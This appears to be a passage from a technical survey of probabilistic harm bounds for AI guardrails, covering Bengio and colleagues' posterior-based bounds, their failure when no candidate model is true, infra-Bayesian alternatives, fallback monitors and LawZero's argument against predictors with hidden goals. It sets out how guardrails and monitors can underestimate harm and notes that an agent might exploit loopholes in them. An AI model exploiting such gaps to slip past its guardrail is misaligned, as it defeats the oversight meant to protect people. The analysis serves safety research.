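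In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues let the agent choose arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no deaths, and counted how often the bound held. With 1,024 equally likely candidates, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the cut-off α is below about 0.001. The bound held far more often than guaranteed at higher cut-offs, but mostly for the safer arms. For actions with a true 50% probability of harm, a high cut-off usually gave an estimate that was too low, so a good overall record can hide failures on the most dangerous actions.

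### Approximating the posterior

The game is small enough that the posterior can be computed exactly. A realistic system would have to estimate it with a neural network and search for a cautious candidate each time it considered an action. Bengio and colleagues warn that the estimates will contain errors and that an agent might learn to exploit loopholes in them.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is optimistic that more computing power could make the system safer, because with enough of it the estimates can converge to the true posterior without additional data. But even an exact posterior can assign too little probability to a danger that is not evident in the data.

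Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) extend this approach in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose training a predictor to estimate posterior probabilities for statements in ordinary language. The training data distinguish established facts from records that someone made a claim, and no part of the training rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted log odds of harm by more than a set amount.

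Their main theorem bounds the probability of obtaining a predictor that is dangerous even behind this guardrail. At any stage of training, this probability is at most CR. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training loss, before training favours any of them, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The theorem does not establish either value, but Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated underestimates, and that C is small because training never rewards such coordination.

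The guarantee is relative to the posterior rather than the true distribution, so it does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data. After 50 ordinary shocks, a predictor that put the probability of harm at 0.12% would match the posterior, although the true figure is 0.58%. The framework also requires at least one candidate to be correct. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. But their prior falls exponentially with program length, so a long correct program would start with very little probability.

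## Bounding harm when no candidate is true

The previous section's bounds hold because the true distribution is one of the candidates and very probably stays plausible. If it is not a candidate, the highest probability of harm among the plausible candidates can fall far below the true probability and stay there.

### How the bound fails

Bengio and colleagues point out that their convergence result for independent data has a counterpart for when every candidate model is wrong. If a single candidate is closest to the truth, the bound is eventually at least as high as the probability of harm that this candidate predicts. But the closest candidate may greatly underestimate the true probability of harm.

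Suppose N(0, 1) and N(0, 25) are again the only candidates for the shocks, with equal priors, and a candidate counts as plausible if it has at least 0.1% of the posterior. At first both are plausible, so the bound on the probability of a shock above 6 is the wide candidate's 11.5%. Six or seven ordinary shocks in a row usually remove the wide candidate, and the bound falls to one in a billion, although the true probability is 0.58%. The other bound, which uses the candidate with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm, usually takes about 17 ordinary shocks to fall to the same figure.

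Early on, the bound swings between 11.5% and one in a billion. It tends to be high just after a large shock, which makes the wide candidate plausible again for a while, and low before the next one. But the evidence favours the narrow candidate on average, and after a thousand shocks the bound is one in a billion in nearly every sample. A regulator with a limit of 0.1% would then approve the device.

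A longer list of candidates may not help. For example, the list could contain 241 normal distributions with mean 0 and variances from 1 to 25 in steps of 0.1. With equal priors and a 5% chance of error, the theorem gives a cut-off of about 0.0002. After a thousand shocks whose squares average 2.2, the largest variance still plausible is 2.6. The bound is then 0.01%, nearly 60 times too low.

The proof for data of any kind breaks at the step where the true probability of the next observation cancels. If the closest candidate θ* takes the place of the true one, the expected factor by which 1/p_t changes is

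Σ P*(z) · m(z)/P_θ*(z)

where m(z) is the averaged prediction. Nothing cancels, and the factor can exceed 1. With the two shock candidates it is infinite, because a very large shock is so much more probable under N(0, 25) than under N(0, 1). A learning rate of 0.025 or less would repair this step, since the central condition then holds. But the repaired theorem would only keep the narrow candidate plausible, and that candidate puts the probability of harm at one in a billion.

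### Is checking realizability as hard as the original problem?

The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the bound moves the safety problem instead of solving it. To rely on the bound in an open-ended setting, someone would have to verify that the list contains a theory that is correct about everything that matters for harm. Anyone who could verify this would already have much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The post adds that the theorem has no weaker version for a list that is only approximately right. The post does not present this as a refutation and treats robustness to misspecification as a hard but tractable mathematical problem.

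Dalrymple and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and their answer applies here too. They add that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it in any other way.

Every method makes assumptions, but some assume much less than others. A steel barrier between a robot arm and a person works if the barrier is strong enough, even if every prediction about the robot is wrong. A general guardrail needs a world model that is right about far more than the strength of a barrier.

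The critique is also too strong for narrow problems, because one can know that a list covers the truth without knowing which candidate is true. If the shocks are independent and the only unknown is how often they exceed 6, that frequency is a single number between 0 and 1, and a fine enough grid contains a candidate within any chosen distance of it. Nobody knows how to write such a list for an AI system that acts in the world at large. The repairs below therefore try to work with a list that is nearly right, or right about only part of the world.

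### Adding an allowance for error

Suppose some plausible candidate Q is within total variation distance ε of the true distribution. By definition, the two then disagree about the probability of any event by at most ε, so

P*(H) ≤ Q(H) + ε ≤ (max of hᵢ over the plausible set) + ε

N(0, 1) is within 0.032 of the true distribution of the shocks. Adding 0.032 to the bound raises it from one in a billion to 3.2%. The new bound is five to six times the true figure, so it is safe.

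But a guardrail with this allowance blocks everything when the limit is below ε. If the limit is 0.1%, an allowance of 3.2% blocks every device, even one whose shocks all follow N(0, 1). An engineer could allow only for the model's error about the probability of harm, rather than about the probability of every event, and 0.58% would then be enough. But to justify that number, the engineer would need to know roughly how probable harm is, which is what the bound was meant to establish.

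The allowance also assumes that the nearly correct candidate stays plausible. For a limited time, a simple argument shows that it probably does. Suppose the candidate's prediction is within ε of the truth at every step. We can then imagine drawing each true observation together with one from the candidate, in such a way that the two agree with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as they agree, the data are exactly what the candidate would have produced, and the original theorem applies to it. Over n steps, the candidate therefore stays plausible with probability at least

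(1 − ε)ⁿ − δ

where δ is the theorem's own chance of error. With ε at 0.032 and δ at 5%, this guarantees 67% after ten shocks, 15% after fifty and nothing after about ninety.

The expression (1 − ε)ⁿ is also Dalrymple and colleagues' lower bound for a policy proven safe under a doubtful model, and it weakens quickly over long periods. For a system that makes one decision per second, it gives:

| Chance of model error per step | One hour | One day | One year |
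|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2.7% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| One in a million | 99.6% | 91.7% | practically 0 |
| One in a billion | 99.9996% | 99.99% | 96.9% |

At one step per second, a 99% guarantee of no errors for a year requires an error rate of about one in three billion steps. Testing can hardly establish this. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below even one in a billion would take about three billion steps without an error, or 95 years. The testers would also have to recognise every error, and conditions would have to stay the same.

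The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every model error as a failure. A model can be wrong at every step without invalidating the proof if all its errors are on the safe side. ε only needs to cover the chance of an error in the dangerous direction, but that chance is no easier to estimate.

### A coarsened posterior inside the guardrail

If a coarsened posterior caps the effective number of observations at 10, the wide candidate typically still has about 0.4% probability after a thousand shocks. This is above the 0.1% cut-off, so the candidate stays plausible and the bound stays at 11.5%, which is safe but 20 times too high.

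The weight varies between samples, and in about one sample in six it is below the cut-off after a thousand shocks. After ten thousand shocks it is almost never below the cut-off, because the average evidence per shock varies less while the cap stays the same.

This guardrail can still approve a safe device. If all the shocks follow N(0, 1), each shock counts about twice as strongly against the wide candidate as it does under the mixture. That candidate's weight falls to about 0.001%, well below the cut-off, and the bound correctly falls to one in a billion.

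This two-candidate example illustrates the method but does not prove a general result. In the long run, the guardrail classifies both devices correctly only if the cap is between about 6.2 and 12.4, and an engineer would have to know the true distributions to work out that range. The guardrail approves the dangerous device if the cap is higher and rejects the safe device if it is lower. The method also relies on the list containing a candidate that overstates the harm. If the list were N(0, 1) and N(0, 2.2), even keeping both would give a bound of 0.0026%, which is 220 times too low.

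### Models that predict only part of the world

Every candidate so far assigns a probability to everything the learner might observe. A partial explanation, which predicts only some of those observations, has fewer ways to be wrong. Bengio and colleagues list bounds based on partial explanations as an open problem, and suggest that such bounds could remove the need for a single candidate that is right about everything.

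Burgess and Cohen, in *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, use models that can make predictions at some times and not others. A weather model, for example, is active only when the next observation concerns the weather. If the set contains an accurate partial model, the combined predictions converge to accuracy at the times when that model is active. They also state a harm bound that holds with probability 1 − δ at those times. This relaxes realizability, since the accurate model need not cover most of the world. But the bound does not apply when the accurate model is inactive, and a harm with an unfamiliar cause may well occur then. They have not yet proved that the bound becomes tight as data accumulate.

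Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, replaces each candidate distribution with a set of distributions. The learner judges an action by its worst expected result over the set. One such set for the shocks could contain every distribution in which each shock comes from N(0, 25) with a probability between 0 and 10%, and from N(0, 1) otherwise. The probability may change in any way from one shock to the next. This set includes the true distribution without anyone having to list it, and the highest probability of harm in the set is 1.15%, about twice the true figure.

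Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove bounds on how well a learner can do with models of this kind. They argue that ordinary realizability is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because the world is far more complex than anything the agent can compute. In one example, a household robot can assign fixed probabilities to how objects move but can describe people's behaviour only as a set of possibilities.

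In each of T rounds, the learner takes an action a and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A model M assigns a set of distributions M(a) to each action. It counts as true if the real distribution is always in the set, even if an adversary picks it after watching the learner. The reward that the model guarantees is

V(M) = max over a of [ min over P in M(a) of E_P[reward] ]

and the regret is T × V(M) minus the learner's expected total reward. Several models can be true at once. A learner with low regret against all of them earns, on average, about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees, or more.

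For problems with a finite number of states and actions, Appel and Kosoy prove a bound on regret over T rounds that grows like √T, where an earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on average regret per round therefore falls by a factor of 10 instead of about 4.6. They do not have an efficient algorithm that achieves the new bound.

These results require only that the truth be consistent with some candidate, which is much easier to satisfy than requiring a candidate to be exactly right. A candidate that contains every distribution is always consistent with the truth, but it guarantees nothing useful. Bounding regret also does not bound harm, because √T is 1,000 after a million rounds, leaving out constants, so the learner may earn nothing in a thousand of them and still meet the bound. Each model also guarantees the same reward in every round whatever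 happened earlier, so the results don't cover harm that ruins all later rounds.

### An experiment with a trapped arm

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds a small infra-Bayesian agent and tests it on a choice between two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In a "safe" world, nothing else can happen. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also gives a reward of −1,000 on about 1% of pulls, judging by the reported losses.

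The Bayesian agent has a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and plans for the worse of the two kinds of world, but it has an ordinary prior over which arm pays better. The results for agents that always choose the action with the best estimated value were:

| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
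|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior ran into, but a Bayesian agent with a cautious prior did equally well. Caution led to high regret when most worlds were safe. A median regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times.

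Aryal and colleagues use "misspecified" to describe a wrong prior. Their model was correct in the sense used here, because the true world was always among those the agents considered. Treating these known possibilities cautiously protected the agent, but the experiment included no danger outside them. The implementation handles only small problems whose states do not change, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

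### Monitoring with a fallback

Another repair is a backup system that takes over when monitors detect an error in the world model. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the backup has to meet a smaller set of core safety requirements. Its world model also makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings, so an error in the main model won't necessarily affect the backup.

How much this helps depends on whether a warning comes before the harm, and it doesn't help if there are no smaller signs first. Suppose a monitor assumes that shocks follow N(0, 1) and switches to the backup at the first shock larger than 4 in either direction. On a safe device it raises a false alarm about once in 16,000 shocks. On the dangerous device it goes off after 47 shocks on average, but in 27% of cases the shock that sets it off is itself above 6, so the harm comes without warning. Lowering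 the threshold to 3 reduces this to 19% but raises the false alarm rate on a safe device to one in 370 shocks.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it stops or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period makes the proof easier and limits how long an undetected error can do damage. But renewal adds nothing to the long-run guarantee if the same wrong model passes each time. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per step, the guarantee is 91.7% for each day but practically zero for a full year. Renewal helps if each check uses evidence about the model from the previous period.

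### LawZero's safety argument

The guarded predictor from the previous section is the "Scientist AI" proposed by LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. In July 2026, LawZero published a formal argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this argument as dependent on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

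The argument targets hidden goals and relies on the claim that a disaster would require many coordinated underestimates of harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues illustrate this with a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They stress that the number is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

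All of these errors are departures from the Bayesian posterior, which is the target of training. The definition of danger uses the posterior too. Write P_n for the posterior prediction after n records, and H for the harmful event. The risk of a predictor is

log odds of H under P_n, if the guarded predictor is in use
− log odds of H under P_n, if the system withholds every answer

and the predictor counts as dangerous if this difference exceeds a chosen limit. The true distribution P* does not appear.

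The argument does not catch errors in the posterior itself. With only the narrow and wide candidates for the shocks, the posterior probability of harm after a thousand observations is one in a billion. A predictor that outputs this figure matches its target exactly, so it does not count as dangerous. If every candidate omits the same hazard, the posterior can understate the risk in all 10,000 of the chatbot's critical turns without any coordination, and training penalises any predictor that departs from it. More computing power brings the predictor closer to the posterior but does not correct the posterior. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

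Their framework excludes this failure partly by assumption. It requires a correct candidate, and it requires every future event to follow a mechanism that was already at work in the past. The second requirement is reasonable for the laws of physics but harder to defend for social behaviour or new technology, unless the models describe these at a very fundamental level.

Even with a correct posterior, the total risk could exceed the limit, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time and many small risks can add up. Suppose each answer may raise the log odds of harm by up to 0.01, and these increases add. A thousand answers could then raise the probability of harm from one in a million to about 2.2%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore assume that the guarded system keeps the total risk below the limit when it uses the exact posterior, and they say that developers must check this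 assumption for each application.

Tests can refute some of the argument's other premises but cannot prove them. For example, if researchers searched among predictors with similar training losses and found many dangerous ones, that would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

LawZero says the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor. For the shocks, one honest mistake is enough to cause harm, because the regulator has to approve the dangerous device only once. For agentic systems, the design puts any goal-directed behaviour into separate code that people can audit. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises an earlier version of the proposal on the grounds that no theorem about training can stop someone from adding unsafe code around the predictor.

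The framework also measures risk relative to withholding every answer, so it assumes that withholding is safe. A guardrail for a moving car could not rely on that assumption and would need a backup action with its own risk assessment.
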